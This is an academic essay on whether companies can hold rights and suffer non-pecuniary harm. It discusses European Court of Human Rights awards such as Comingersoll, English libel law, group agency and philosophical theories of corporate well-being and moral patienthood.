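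The judgment also raises a problem that Himmelseher discusses as a form of discrimination against domestic companies. A power company owned by the German state cannot invoke fundamental rights, but a rival owned by the Swedish state may be able to. Penetration would deny rights to both. The danger test can justify the difference, at least if the German state has political means of protecting its company that Sweden lacks.

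### Rights tied to human characteristics

Some disputes are about the right more than the holder. Ehlers counts the general right of personality, which protects such things as privacy and reputation, among the borderline cases. It includes the right to decide who may listen to one's spoken words. For example, a manager negotiates by telephone for Anna and Bruno's company, and the other side secretly lets a third person listen in. Both tests favour protection, because the company has free individuals behind it and is in the same position as a human litigant if a court uses the eavesdropper's evidence against it. But the right's purpose also matters. A company that speaks through its manager has use for the right if it exists so that speakers can choose their audience and adapt what they say to it, but not if it exists to protect the spontaneity of intimate conversation.

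The privilege against self-incrimination shows the limits of both tests more clearly. When a prosecutor demands documents from Dana's one-person company, the company faces the power of the state and has a person, Dana, behind it. If these facts were enough, the company would have the privilege. But if the privilege exists to spare people an ordeal, as its American counterpart arguably does, then its nature makes it unsuitable for a company. Dana may still need protection when the documents incriminate her, but she can claim that in her own name.

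Austria's Constitutional Court relies on this kind of argument much more than on a general theory. *Notes on the Austrian Discourse on Moral Persons as Addressees* (Silaghi 2026) shows that the court interprets each provision of Austria's own constitutional law separately, and often goes straight to the merits of a company's complaint without discussing whether the company can hold the right. When the court excludes legal persons, it usually says that a right is "strictly personal" or restricted to human beings by its nature. In one early case it held that "everyone" in the guarantee of religious freedom meant only human beings. In another it held that legal persons could not complain of unequal treatment on grounds such as birth or sex, because they have neither.

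Austrian judges can therefore decide many cases without choosing between penetration and the danger test. Their method works best for characteristics a company plainly lacks, such as sex. It is less helpful for reputation, which a company has in some sense, although it cannot feel humiliated by losing it.

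## Whether a company can suffer non-pecuniary harm

A company that loses customers because of a false rumour can usually claim its lost profits, which a court can assess without considering whether the company has feelings. Non-pecuniary harm is harm other than loss of money, such as distress or damage to reputation. Courts in several countries have awarded companies damages for this kind of harm too. If those awards compensate a real loss, they give some support to the own-interest account, since a company could then lose something that appears neither in its accounts nor in the value of Anna's and Bruno's shares.

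Harm is subjective if it consists in how someone feels, and objective otherwise. A shopkeeper whose neighbours wrongly think he is a thief suffers objective harm, the loss of his good name, even if he never finds out. If he does find out, he will also be upset, which is subjective harm. Because a company cannot be upset, the legal arguments are about whether it can suffer objective harm and whether its managers' feelings can count as harm to it.

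### Seventeen years in the Lisbon courts

The leading case is *Comingersoll S.A. v. Portugal* (2000), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Comingersoll, a Portuguese equipment company, held eight bills of exchange (written orders to pay a fixed sum on a fixed date) worth 6,812,106 escudos in total. The debtor, another company, did not pay, and in October 1982 Comingersoll asked a Lisbon court to enforce the bills.

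Such proceedings ought to be quick, because nobody has to work out how much the debtor owes. The trial court took until June 1986 to decide in the debtor's favour, and the appeal court reversed its decision in February 1989. The debtor then spent more than three years applying for legal aid, appealing against the refusals and disputing the bill of costs. Meanwhile a third company had objected to the enforcement. The trial court set the objection aside until 1993 and then took another four years and eight months to give directions on it. The case was still pending when the European Court ruled in April 2000, about seventeen and a half years after it began.

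Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time, and all seventeen judges held that Portugal had violated it. Comingersoll claimed 20,000,000 escudos as the current value of the debt. The judges rejected this claim because they could not predict how the Lisbon proceedings would end. The company also claimed 5,000,000 escudos for non-pecuniary damage, arguing that the right to a timely hearing is universal and that legal persons should have the same protection as natural ones.

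The Portuguese government replied that damages for slow proceedings are meant to make up for anxiety, uncertainty and the mental stress of waiting. It argued that only human beings have such feelings, so a company could never be entitled to compensation for them.

The Court awarded Comingersoll 1,500,000 escudos, or about 7,500 euros. It found no common European rule, but courts in several countries had left room for such awards. Its main argument of principle was that Convention rights have to be effective in practice. Money is the principal form of redress that the Court can order, so it must be able to order it for companies too. In paragraph 35 it listed what judges should take into account:

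- the company's reputation;
- uncertainty in planning decisions;
- disruption in the management of the company, the effects of which no method can calculate precisely;
- "albeit to a lesser degree", the anxiety and inconvenience of the management team.

The Court then reasoned that the delay "must have caused" considerable inconvenience and prolonged uncertainty to Comingersoll, its directors and its shareholders. It did not cite any decision that the company had postponed or any manager who had been distressed.

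### Judge Rozakis's objection

Judge Christos Rozakis, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the award but would not count the managers' anxiety. He thought the majority had taken this idea from a case in which the Court compensated a Turkish political party for the frustration of its members and founders. He argued that a party is a looser organization than a company, and that the right in that case was the members' own freedom of association. He called a company "an independent living organism" that the law protects as such. Since the Convention lets non-governmental organizations complain as victims in their own right, he saw no reason to base their compensation on human feelings.

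The government argued that the damages are for distress and that only human beings feel distress. Rozakis rejected the first premise and could accept the second. The majority also rejected the first, since three of its four kinds of harm are not feelings, but it partly accommodated the second by looking for human beings whose distress could count.

Taken literally, the phrase about a living organism is a strong form of Gierke's real-entity theory, and it hardly describes a company as new as Dana's. But Rozakis's conclusion requires only that a company have attributes of its own, such as a reputation, that the state can damage. This claim is much easier to accept, but it proves less, because damaging a thing's reputation does not necessarily harm the thing itself. For example, a false story that damages Roquefort's reputation harms the people who make and sell the cheese.

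The majority does not separate a company from its people when deciding how much to pay, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's rules on who may complain, which do separate them. *Blurring the line between natural and legal persons in a company’s compensation* (Ward, 2024) contrasts the majority's approach with *Agrotexim*, where the Court refused to hear shareholders, and with *Anttila v Finland*. Anttila chaired a publishing company, was one of its two shareholders and edited its magazine. When the Finnish authorities restricted what the magazine could print, the Court rejected his complaint because the measure affected only the interests of the companies.

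The Court took no evidence about the distress of people in Anttila's position and did not make sure that the right people received the money. This counts against defending the majority on the ground that such people have no other way to bring their distress before the Court.

### Helplessness, dignity and small sums

In *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights attributed feelings to the company itself. Centro Europa 7 had won a licence for national television in 1999 but could not broadcast until 2009, because Italian laws let existing channels keep the frequencies it needed. It claimed more than two billion euros for its financial losses and 10 million euros for non-pecuniary damage, including the frustration and anxiety of watching the market develop without it. The Court held that the violations must have caused the company prolonged uncertainty and "feelings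 of helplessness and frustration".

By nine votes to eight, the judges awarded 10,000,000 euros as a single sum for all the damage, including wasted investment and lost earnings. The award matches the company's non-pecuniary claim only by coincidence or convenience, and it is impossible to tell how much was for helplessness. The Court also unanimously declined to treat the company's representative, Mr Di Stefano, as an applicant, although he could actually have felt helpless. The published dissents concerned matters such as time limits and the lack of an expert valuation, and none questioned whether a company can have feelings. The most charitable interpretation is that the Court was speaking loosely about the managers' feelings.

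Four years later, in *Index.hu v. Hungary*, the European Court of Human Rights was more careful. Internet users had posted rude comments about a company that ran two property websites. Hungarian courts held a news portal and an association of internet companies responsible for infringing the company's personality rights. The European Court found that this violated the portal's and association's freedom of expression. It reasoned that an individual's reputation can affect his dignity, whereas a company's commercial reputation lacks this moral dimension. It said that companies' commercial success is protected because it benefits shareholders, employees and the wider economy.

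This is compatible with *Comingersoll*, because a reputation can belong to a company and still matter only for what it does for people. Raz thought the same about corporate interests in general. *Index.hu* does not identify an interest that companies have for their own sake. The Court relied on the interests of members and outsiders, and even suggested that the comments might have hurt the person behind the company.

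Recent awards have mostly been small. In *G.I.E.M. v. Italy* (2023), Italian authorities had confiscated land from companies that were not parties to the criminal proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights again mentioned inconvenience to the companies, their directors and their shareholders. It awarded 10,000 euros each to two of the companies and an individual applicant, Mr Gironda.

In 2002, French authorities seized a castle from a property company because they suspected it had been bought with the proceeds of crime. Squatters and looters damaged it while the state held it. The French courts refused compensation because the company had not proved gross fault by the state. In *SCI Le Château du Francport c. France* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights held that the burden of proof lay on the state. In a further judgment in June 2024, the Court awarded 2,000,000 euros for financial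 loss and 10,000 of the 20,000 euros claimed for non-pecuniary damage. The company said it had suffered deep distress. The Court referred instead to significant inconvenience, which it said both the company and its administrators, "natural persons", must have suffered. Ward points out that the administrators' inconvenience was part of the Court's reason for making an award at all, not just for setting the amount.

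In *Theo National Construct S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights considered what it called a "raider attack". In arbitrary proceedings, Moldovan courts had stripped the company of its half share in another firm. The company claimed over 4.3 million euros in financial losses but received nothing for them, because it had not documented them properly or shown that the violation caused them. It also claimed 35,000 euros for distress to its management and disruption to its plans in Romania. On 30 April the Court awarded 6,000 euros for this non-pecuniary harm, with a single sentence of reasoning that referred to "the circumstances of the case" and to equity.

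| Case | Non-pecuniary claim | Award | Whose inconvenience the Court mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comingersoll* (2000) | About 25,000 euros | About 7,500 euros | The company, its directors and its shareholders |
| *G.I.E.M.* (2023), award to the company Falgest | 150,000 euros | 10,000 euros | The companies, their directors and their shareholders |
| *SCI Le Château* (2024) | 20,000 euros | 10,000 euros | The company and its administrators |
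| *Theo National Construct* (2026) | 35,000 euros | 6,000 euros | Nobody's |

Judge Georgios Serghides agreed with the result in *Theo National Construct* but wrote separately to give the reasons the judgment had omitted. He argued that a company has neither consciousness nor feelings, so its non-pecuniary damage must be objective, such as harm to its reputation, goodwill, organizational stability or certainty in the conduct of business. Its directors' anxiety may be real, but it is not damage to the company.

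Serghides reaches a conclusion close to Rozakis's, but his reason for protecting companies is quite different. Rozakis thought that companies deserve protection as autonomous entities, whereas Serghides holds that the Convention exists to protect human beings and their dignity, and that its extension to companies is "functional, not anthropomorphic".

### England and Italy

English judges have discussed the same problem mainly in libel cases. In *Jameel v Wall Street Journal Europe* (House of Lords, 2006), a newspaper had reported that the Saudi authorities were monitoring bank accounts to prevent their use in funding terrorism, and had named a Saudi business group. The group's president and one of its companies sued, and a jury awarded them £40,000 in total, according to *Wall St Journal wins Reynolds case*, a note by the London barristers' chambers 5RB. According to Litigation Letter's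 *Right to freedom of expression*, the company had a commercial reputation in the UK but neither traded nor owned property there. It was therefore difficult to say what money the company had lost in England.

In *Jameel*, the Lords voted three to two to keep the rule that a trading company can sue for libel without proving financial loss. The Solicitors Journal reports Lord Bingham's reasoning that a company's good name, like an individual's, is "a thing of value". A libel can make people less willing to deal with the company and its staff less proud to work there. Lord Hoffmann thought a company should have to prove damage to its reputation as it would with other assets, because a company has no soul and its reputation is only a commercial asset, whereas an individual's reputation is part of his personality. Oliphant (2006) reports that Baroness Hale would have required a company to show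 that the libel was likely to cause it financial loss. The newspaper won on a separate defence for reporting in the public interest.

Parliament later moved towards the dissenters' position. Under the Defamation Act 2013, which covers England and Wales, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to the claimant's reputation. If the claimant is a body that trades for profit, the harm counts as serious only if it has caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, which means a business can no longer sue over harm to its reputation alone. A charity that does not trade for profit is exempt from this condition, so under the Act some organizations can still suffer serious harm to their reputations without losing money.

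In 2007 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, held in judgment no. 12929 that a legal person can recover non-pecuniary damages for an injury to its image, in addition to any financial loss it proves. The court described the harm as a loss of esteem for the organization, which can affect how the people who run it act and how outsiders regard it. It treated this harm as a consequence of the violation, separate from the violation itself.

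### Compensation for the people

A proxy theorist will read these awards as compensation for the people behind the company, and many passages fit this reading. The Court counted the managers' anxiety in *Comingersoll* and the administrators' inconvenience in the castle case, and it compensated the Turkish party for its members' and founders' frustration. The reading also makes sense of Centro Europa 7's feelings of helplessness, which would be those of the people behind the company.

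The main difficulty is that the money goes to the company. It can make good Anna's and Bruno's financial losses through their shares, but it does not compensate a manager for anxiety. Suppose a manager worried about an unpaid debt for eight years and then retired. If the company receives 7,500 euros a decade later, the shareholders become slightly richer, but the manager gets nothing unless the company passes the money on, which the Court did not require.

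The amounts awarded do not seem to depend on how many people suffered or how badly. In *G.I.E.M.*, the Court did not count the directors or ask how they had coped. The managers' feelings probably make the judges more comfortable about paying a company, but they do not explain well what the payments do.

### Compensation for impaired functioning

The rest of the list in paragraph 35 concerns harm to how the company works. A firm finds it harder to plan when it does not know for seventeen years whether it will recover a debt, and harder to recruit when its name is damaged. Both can happen even if no manager is distressed. Rozakis and Serghides both wanted the Court to rely on such harm alone. Theo National Construct's complaint about its Romanian plans concerned the same kind of harm.

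A sceptic may say that a company's non-pecuniary harm is just financial loss that nobody can measure. If Anna and Bruno's company has to put off opening a second warehouse, it loses the profit the warehouse would have made. If its directors spend forty hours in meetings about the lawsuit, those hours cost it money. The Court described disruption as something that no precise method can calculate, which suggests that some of it would count as ordinary pecuniary damage if there were a better method. In *Centro Europa 7*, the Court did not try to separate the two kinds of damage.

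For a company that exists only to make money, the sceptic seems to be largely right. It is hard to think of a disruption that would harm such a company without making it poorer, now or later. The objection is less convincing for organizations with other aims. If the authorities unlawfully close a choir's rehearsal room for a year, the choir may save on rent, but it gives no concerts, which are the reason it exists. The exemption for charities in the Defamation Act makes more sense on this view than on Lord Hoffmann's, although Parliament may simply have wanted to stop large companies from silencing critics.

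The judgments also contain very little evidence of impaired functioning. The Court usually infers that the violation "must have caused" it, but a firm could conceivably have done better because of a violation, for instance if an unpaid debt led it to check its customers more carefully. Even if one accepts the inference, a choir that cannot sing may be worse off itself or merely less useful to its singers and audience, depending on what well-being is.

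### Awards without harm

The payments might instead mark the violation of a right without compensating any harm. A legalist could easily accept this. The small round sums give it some support. The Court gave Mr Gironda 10,000 euros, the same amount each company received, even though he could feel distress and Italy had also violated his right to the presumption of innocence. The sentence that explains the award in *Theo National Construct* does not mention any harm. In *Comingersoll*, the Court argued that the right to a timely hearing can be effective only if the Court can award money, and this argument did not depend on what companies can suffer.

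English libel law has a similar idea. A 2003 High Court judgment, published by The National Archives, distinguishes three purposes of general damages: to compensate for hurt feelings, to compensate for injury to reputation, and to vindicate the claimant. It repeats an older remark that a company can suffer only "in its pocket" and concludes that a company that cannot show a loss will often need only a modest sum for vindication. But vindication differs slightly from marking a violation, because it is meant to show the public that the allegation was unfounded, and this repairs a reputation that the libel may have damaged.

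Officially, the Strasbourg court also awards compensation for damage, not for the violation itself. Article 41 of the Convention provides for just satisfaction to "the injured party" where necessary, and whether a company receives an award depends on the circumstances of the case. In *Scordino v Italy*, the Grand Chamber adopted a strong but rebuttable presumption that excessively long proceedings cause non-pecuniary damage. Letting a state rebut the presumption would be pointless if the violation alone were enough for an award. In practice, though, states rarely manage to rebut it, so it has much the same effect as a fixed payment for the violation.

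A court can also mark a violation without awarding money. The Hungarian courts in the *Index.hu* litigation declared that the comments had infringed the company's personality rights and ordered the defendants to pay its legal costs, but awarded no damages for non-pecuniary harm. The European Court sometimes holds that its finding of a violation is sufficient satisfaction. When it also awards a company 6,000 euros, it presumably thinks that the finding leaves some harm uncompensated, most plausibly impaired functioning. But the Court has given little evidence of this impairment, so its awards only weakly support the claim that companies have interests of their own.

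## Whether an organization can be better or worse off

Philosophers who think a choir itself can be worse off without a rehearsal room often start from the idea that an organization is an agent with its own judgments and aims.

### A vote among three directors

List and Pettit, who defend group agency, argue that an organization can hold judgments that most of its members reject. Suppose Anna and Bruno's company has a third director, Clara, and the board is considering a second warehouse. All three agree that the company should open it if and only if there is enough demand to fill it and the bank will lend at an affordable rate, but they disagree about whether both conditions are met.

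| | Enough demand? | Affordable loan? | Open the warehouse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the two conditions and let those results decide, the company decides to open a warehouse that two of the three oppose. If they vote only on the warehouse, the company decides against it. Pettit describes this choice between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) gives an example in which judges must order a retrial if the trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge accepts only the first ground, another only the second, and the third neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground.

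If the board followed the majority on every question, it would hold that both conditions are met, that meeting them is enough, and yet that the company should not open the warehouse. To be consistent, the company has to depart from the majority on at least one question. If there were three conditions and each director doubted a different one, every condition would pass by two votes to one, and the company could even decide to open a warehouse that all its directors opposed.

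List and Pettit proved a general result of this kind for logically connected questions. No procedure can treat all members alike, accept any consistent opinions they bring, always produce complete and consistent judgments, and settle every question by the same rule from the members' opinions on that question alone. They conclude that a group that reasons consistently has attitudes of its own. *The normative standing of group agents* (2012) explains that they combine this conclusion with the principle that good explanations of what groups do should not appeal to forces above individual attitudes and behaviour.

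Critics reply that the directors may be voting tactically. Bruno thinks there is enough demand, but he opposes the warehouse and knows that the board will vote on the conditions. If he votes that demand is too low, that condition fails and the board rejects the warehouse. The company's "judgment" about demand then results only from Bruno's tactics. This weakens the evidence for a group mind in some cases, but directors do not always vote tactically, and the company still needs a way to reach consistent decisions.

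Even if the company is an agent, it does not follow that anything is good or bad for it. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and returns to a dirty patch has something like an aim and acts on it, but few people think it is worse off when its battery dies. Even human beings can achieve an aim without benefiting, as when someone gives up her health to care for a relative. In a note quoted in Silver's *Can a Corporation be Worthy of Moral Consideration?* (2018), List and Pettit take it as a working assumption that groups lack whatever makes individual human beings distinctively valuable, such as "sentience of the right kind". Showing that an agent has interests requires a theory of well-being.

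### Three theories of well-being

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, argues that most theories of well-being apply to organized groups as well as to individuals. He means groups with some internal structure and a way of making decisions, such as firms, states and non-profits. He assumes that the same theory of well-being is true of everything that has well-being, so a theory of what is good for Anna also has to cover what, if anything, is good for her company.

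Hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse. If pleasure is a felt experience, a company that feels nothing gets none from a record profit. But some hedonists think the pleasure that matters is the attitude of being pleased about something, which one can have without any particular feeling. Takahashi thinks that groups can have this attitude if they can have desires. In Dana's one-person company, though, it is hard to say what the company's being pleased would amount to beyond Dana's being pleased.

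On the simple desire-satisfaction theory, someone is better off to the extent that their desires are fulfilled, even if they don't feel satisfied or know about it. Takahashi offers two reasons for thinking that companies have desires. First, we ordinarily attribute goals and plans to organizations, such as a charity's plan to fight poverty by investing in agriculture, and a desire may be little more than such a goal. Second, according to functionalists about the mind, a state is a desire because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. If a company has desires, the supplier's failure to deliver can frustrate them and so make the company worse off.

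*Desire, disagreement, and corporate mental states* (2023) rejects the view that corporate agents have irreducible mental states. If they have none, talk of what a company wants may be shorthand for what its directors and shareholders want. Satisfying those desires would then benefit the directors and shareholders.

The simple desire theory also has odd consequences for organizations. Suppose a charity wants to rid a district of malaria, and the government does so before the charity has treated anyone. The theory implies that the charity is better off because it got what it wanted, even though it achieved nothing and will probably close. Some desire theorists count only desires about one's own life, because people also want things that hardly affect them. A charity's desire to survive would count, but not every organization has that desire, and it is hard to say which of a charity's other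 desires are about its own life.

Dana might also try to benefit her company by passing a resolution that it should want only what it already has. A functionalist can reasonably reply that the resolution does not create a desire unless it changes how the company behaves.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. These lists commonly include achievement, knowledge and virtue, and Takahashi thinks that groups can certainly achieve things and can perhaps know things and act virtuously. A choir that sings a difficult mass achieves something that no singer could achieve alone, so on this theory closing its rehearsal room deprives it of a good. However, the lists often include friendship and pleasure too. One could think that achievement is good only for beings that are also capable of goods like those, which would exclude the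 choir because only its singers can have friends.

Tretyakov's *Corporate Identity and Group Dignity* takes a similar approach in legal theory. It starts from the real-entity theory and defines group dignity as respect for an independent corporate will that realizes basic group goods.

### A raise for no good reason

Takahashi argues that a company's well-being is not just the sum of its people's well-being. In Takahashi's example, a company raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. The employees and shareholders gain, but we may well think the decision is bad for the company, since it is losing assets. If a company's well-being were just that sum, the own-interest account would add little to the proxy account.

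The description is harder to accept when figures are added. Suppose Anna and Bruno's solvent company pays 60,000 euros to its staff and a dividend of 20,000 euros to each owner. The company now has 100,000 euros less. If its shares are worth its net assets, and leaving tax aside, Anna and Bruno have each gained 20,000 euros in cash and lost 50,000 in the value of their shares. Together they are 60,000 euros poorer, the same amount the staff gained. Calling the payment bad for the company may be just a way of saying that it is bad for the owners.

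In some versions of the case, the owners gain. If the company is insolvent and its shares are already worthless, a dividend makes the owners richer at the creditors' expense, though it would normally be unlawful. Anna and Bruno could also take the dividend and then sell their shares to buyers who have not noticed that the money is gone, so that the buyers lose. In both versions, the people who lose were not owners when the dividend was paid, and our sense that something bad has happened may be about them.

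Silver makes a similar argument about the long term. An investment might pay off only after all the shareholders have sold, all the staff have left and new customers have replaced the old ones. It would be good for the company but not for any of its current members. But it would be good for the new shareholders and staff. These cases refute the view that a company's good is the good of its current members, but not a proxy theory that counts whoever the members are over time.

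A better test would be an organization whose loss harms nobody else. Suppose the choir has 10,000 euros in savings and no debts, and nobody has come to its concerts for years. The singers are tired of it, so they share out the money, as its rules allow, and disband. If anything is bad for the choir, this surely is, since it loses both its savings and its existence. But many people would say that nothing bad has happened to anyone. Someone who thinks that organizations have well-being can reply that these people are assuming the point in dispute, that only conscious beings can be harmed.

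### The consciousness requirement

That assumption is widespread. Takahashi calls it the consciousness requirement, on which something has well-being only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. Being able to acquire that capacity is not enough. The requirement is slightly weaker than requiring sentience, because a being could conceivably have experiences that never felt good or bad.

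Lovett and Riedener give a short argument from this requirement:

1. Organizations are not phenomenally conscious.
2. Only phenomenally conscious beings have welfare.
3. Therefore organizations have no welfare.

The second premise follows from hedonism, if pleasures and pains are experiences. They think it also follows from more attractive theories. For example, one might hold that friendships, knowledge and projects improve a person's life only if she endorses having them, and that endorsing something means feeling positively towards it. On this view, a project does a company no good even if the board resolves that it is worthwhile, because the company feels nothing about the project.

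Takahashi accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but denies the second. He objects that the second premise relies on theories in which only conscious experience can affect well-being, and cites Gwen Bradford's observation that most philosophers reject such theories. His objection doesn't quite fit the endorsement theory, in which the friendship itself is a benefit, but only if one feels positively about it. He is right, though, that Lovett and Riedener give no argument for this theory. If endorsing a project can consist in being disposed to support it and to resist giving it up, then companies can endorse projects. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether endorsement has to be felt.

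Takahashi cannot rely on majority opinion, because Bradford also acknowledges that the consciousness requirement is widely accepted among philosophers. Many apparently accept it while holding theories of well-being that do not entail it. Takahashi sees this as a reason to give up the requirement, but these philosophers could equally well revise their theories.

### What we owe to a university

If organizations have no welfare, it is puzzling that we seem to owe them anything. Lovett and Riedener imagine someone who signs a contract with the University of Oxford to set up a graduate programme and then does nothing. He seems to have wronged the university. A successful lawyer who grew up in an orphanage seems to owe it gratitude when it runs short of money. Yet we don't seem to owe organizations everything we owe people, since Goldman Sachs has no right to vote and breaking up Standard Oil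 was not comparable to killing John D. Rockefeller.

These debts are hard to explain as debts to individuals. The officials who made the contract may have since left Oxford, and the duty is not owed to them once they leave. The orphanage's staff may only have been doing their jobs, which on the usual view creates no debt of gratitude. And the man who broke the contract has to compensate the university, which he cannot do by buying wine for individual professors.

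Features of the organization alone do not explain the pattern either. If rational agency is the source of moral claims, Goldman Sachs should have a claim to vote and Standard Oil should have a weighty claim to go on existing. If welfare is the source, organizations have either no claims, because they lack welfare, or too many, because they have it. Lovett and Riedener also reject the proposal that welfare grounds the right to life and the right to vote, while agency grounds claims to gratitude and kept promises. They call it ad hoc because destroying an agent impairs its agency at least as much as breaking a promise to it does.

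Lovett and Riedener therefore combine the two approaches in what they call the Group Interest View. On this view, the interests that matter are individuals' interests in taking part in what an organization does. People who run a good restaurant together gain more than the separate benefits of doing something well and having company. They think group agency is especially valuable because organizations can do things that no individual could, such as caring for thousands of orphans over a century. Taking part in something valuable is good for people provided they do so willingly, so a cook enslaved by the restaurant gets no such benefit.

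Breaking a promise to the university makes it harder for the university to act on its expectations. This sets back the interests of the people who act through it, and strictly speaking, they have the claim, not the university.

Explaining gratitude takes an extra step, because a person's interest in keeping her money would normally outweigh the staff's interest in receiving a donation. Lovett and Riedener hold that when something valuable has benefited us because of what makes it valuable, we have strong reason to want it to do well. So the lawyer ought to want the orphanage to survive. Her interest in keeping her money is therefore not legitimate, and the staff's interest prevails.

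This view could help to justify the Strasbourg court's practice of awarding damages to the company even when the court mentions the managers' anxiety. If the managers have lost the chance to take part in a well-functioning organization, compensating the organization is a sensible way to restore that chance, although it doesn't help a manager who has already retired.

The view is less helpful for Dana's company, where nobody acts as part of a group. A promise to supply the company with paper is presumably as binding as a promise to supply the university. Lovett and Riedener do not claim that every duty connected with an organization rests on the interest in group agency, so they can say that this promise protects Dana's ordinary interests. But then two very similar contracts are binding for different reasons.

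### Depressed Daisy and Intermittent Life

Takahashi also argues that a company could have well-being even if hedonism were true. In his Depressed Daisy case, a woman lives happily until a car accident deprives her of the capacity for desire, pleasure and pain. She is still awake and can talk and understand people. If hedonism is true, her life can no longer go well or badly for her. Yet she seems to be worse off than before the accident, which makes sense only if she still has some level of well-being, presumably zero. Takahashi adds that she seems to be as well off as Noah, whose pleasures and pains always cancel out exactly, whereas a chair has no level of well-being.

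If this is right, something can have a level of well-being even if that level can only be zero, so hedonism does not strictly entail the consciousness requirement. But Daisy meets that requirement. A hedonist can say that she is at zero because she is conscious, and that companies, like chairs, have no level at all. The case gives no reason to think that a company is more like Daisy than like a chair.

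A well-being of zero would not help the own-interest account much either. A company permanently at zero loses no well-being when the supplier fails to deliver. Takahashi suggests that we might still have duties to be honest with it and to keep our promises, and might even have reason to develop technology that would let it rise above zero. But the duty to keep a promise to such a company would not protect any interest it now has, so an interest theorist could not use that duty to explain the company's claim.

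Takahashi's other case, Intermittent Life, is meant as a direct counterexample. Ian loses the capacity for consciousness in an accident when he is five and spends thirty years in a vegetative state. He recovers and has five healthy years before a second accident leaves him in a vegetative state for another thirty. He recovers again and dies five years later, aged 75. We can say that this life was unfortunate for Ian, so we can attribute well-being to him over his life as a whole. But he lacked the capacity for consciousness for sixty years, and Takahashi thinks it is at best indeterminate whether Ian, considered as someone who lived for 75 years, had that capacity.

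A natural reply is that Ian had the capacity for fifteen years, and that this is enough. A woman who could play the violin for only fifteen years may still have had a musical life. Companies never have the capacity, so they would remain excluded. Takahashi considers a version of the requirement on which someone has well-being at a given time only if they have the capacity at that time. He objects that its defenders need to explain why having well-being at some times makes Ian a subject of lifetime well-being. He also thinks that whatever applies to well-being at a time should apply to a whole life. But if how well a life goes depends on how well things go for someone at various times during it, Ian seems to be a subject of lifetime well-being simply because he had well-being at some times, which no company ever does.

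### The weakened requirement

Because of Ian's case, Takahashi proposes a weaker consciousness requirement, under which something has well-being only if it has the capacity for phenomenal consciousness or one of its parts has well-being.

He reaches this through perdurantism, the theory that people have parts in time as well as in space. On this theory, Ian's first five years are a part of Ian. To show that this part has well-being of its own, Takahashi imagines an identical twin, Ivan, who lives exactly as Ian does until the first accident kills him. Ivan had well-being, and Ian's first five years differ from Ivan only in what happened afterwards, which should not matter. So Ian as a whole may lack the capacity for consciousness but has a part with well-being. Takahashi then extends the condition from parts in time to parts in space.

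A company that has people as parts can meet this condition. So can a company whose only members are other companies, as long as those companies have people in them. An apple cannot, nor can software that is not conscious and has no conscious parts. Meeting the condition does not guarantee well-being, since something must still count as good for the company under a theory such as desire satisfaction.

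One could object that Takahashi added the condition after the "or" only to let groups in. He credits David Enoch with raising this objection and cites Andrew Lee, who thinks that a disjunctive theory of who has well-being is unsatisfying unless its conditions have something in common. Takahashi replies that in both cases the capacity for consciousness is found within the thing itself. An apple is red because its outer parts are red, and a group might similarly have some properties because its parts have them. If everything counts as a part of itself, he can also drop the "or" and require only that some part have the capacity for consciousness.

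This deals with the wording but leaves a deeper problem. An apple becomes redder as its skin does. In the case of the unjustified raise, the company is supposed to become worse off as its people become better off, so its well-being cannot come from theirs the way an apple's colour comes from its skin. Takahashi distinguishes between what makes something eligible for well-being and what determines how much it has. The members' consciousness could make the company eligible, while its own desires determine how well it is doing. But it is then unclear why eligibility should depend on their consciousness. If satisfying a company's desires is good for it, and those desires come from its decision procedure, it should not matter whether the people who carry out the procedure feel anything.

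The weakened requirement may also be too permissive. A crowded lift and a forest with animals in it both have conscious parts. On some theories of parts and wholes, even Anna and the Eiffel Tower together make up an object. Takahashi is not troubled by ecosystems, because the requirement is only a necessary condition, but he concedes that he may have to restrict what counts as a relevant part. That could make it harder for companies to meet the requirement, since someone who owns ten shares in a bank is probably not part of the bank, though an employee might be.

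Takahashi's view does not depend on the weakened requirement. He considers the argument from theories of well-being the most straightforward case for it, and that argument is more convincing than the cases of Daisy and Ian. It will persuade people who think that satisfied desires or achievements can benefit something that never feels anything. Those who find this unbelievable may take it as a reason to add a consciousness requirement to their theory of well-being.

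### Agents as moral patients

Silver argues that anyone who already believes companies are agents should also regard them as moral patients, meaning beings to which we can owe something for their own sake, apart from what we owe to their members. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a moral patient, so he considers five views.

Some environmental ethicists require only that things can go better or worse for a being relative to its ends. The philosopher Paul Taylor thought even microscopic organisms deserve some respect on this basis. A company that aims at profit and a larger market share seems to qualify too. Kantians require the ability to reason about what to do, and believers in group agency think the company does this when its board votes on the warehouse. Silver is convincing about both views, because it would be strange to insist that the company reasons about its aims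 and then deny that it has aims or can reason.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska holds the more demanding view that full moral status requires the capacity to care about something, which involves emotions such as joy, fear and grief. Silver replies that value judgments might play the same role as emotions in organizing an agent's conduct, and that a company's values can guide whom it hires and what it invests in. This may be enough for a kind of caring, but it leaves out most of what Jaworska describes.

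On the fourth view, a moral patient must be able to feel pleasure and pain. Silver thinks that companies may have states that function in similar ways. For example, a company may lay people off after a loss, or pay for champagne when it wins an award as a good employer. He accepts that a full demonstration would be difficult, and these examples give his view little support, because the employees are the ones who enjoy the champagne and suffer from the layoffs.

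The last view requires consciousness. Silver argues that those who attribute plans, values and practical reasoning to companies are in a poor position to rule out that companies are conscious, because companies are so unlike us that we might not notice. He does not claim to prove that they are conscious, but he thinks the moral stakes are too high to assume that they are not. But if a company feels nothing, any weight we give to its supposed experiences may mean giving less to the interests of its workers or customers.

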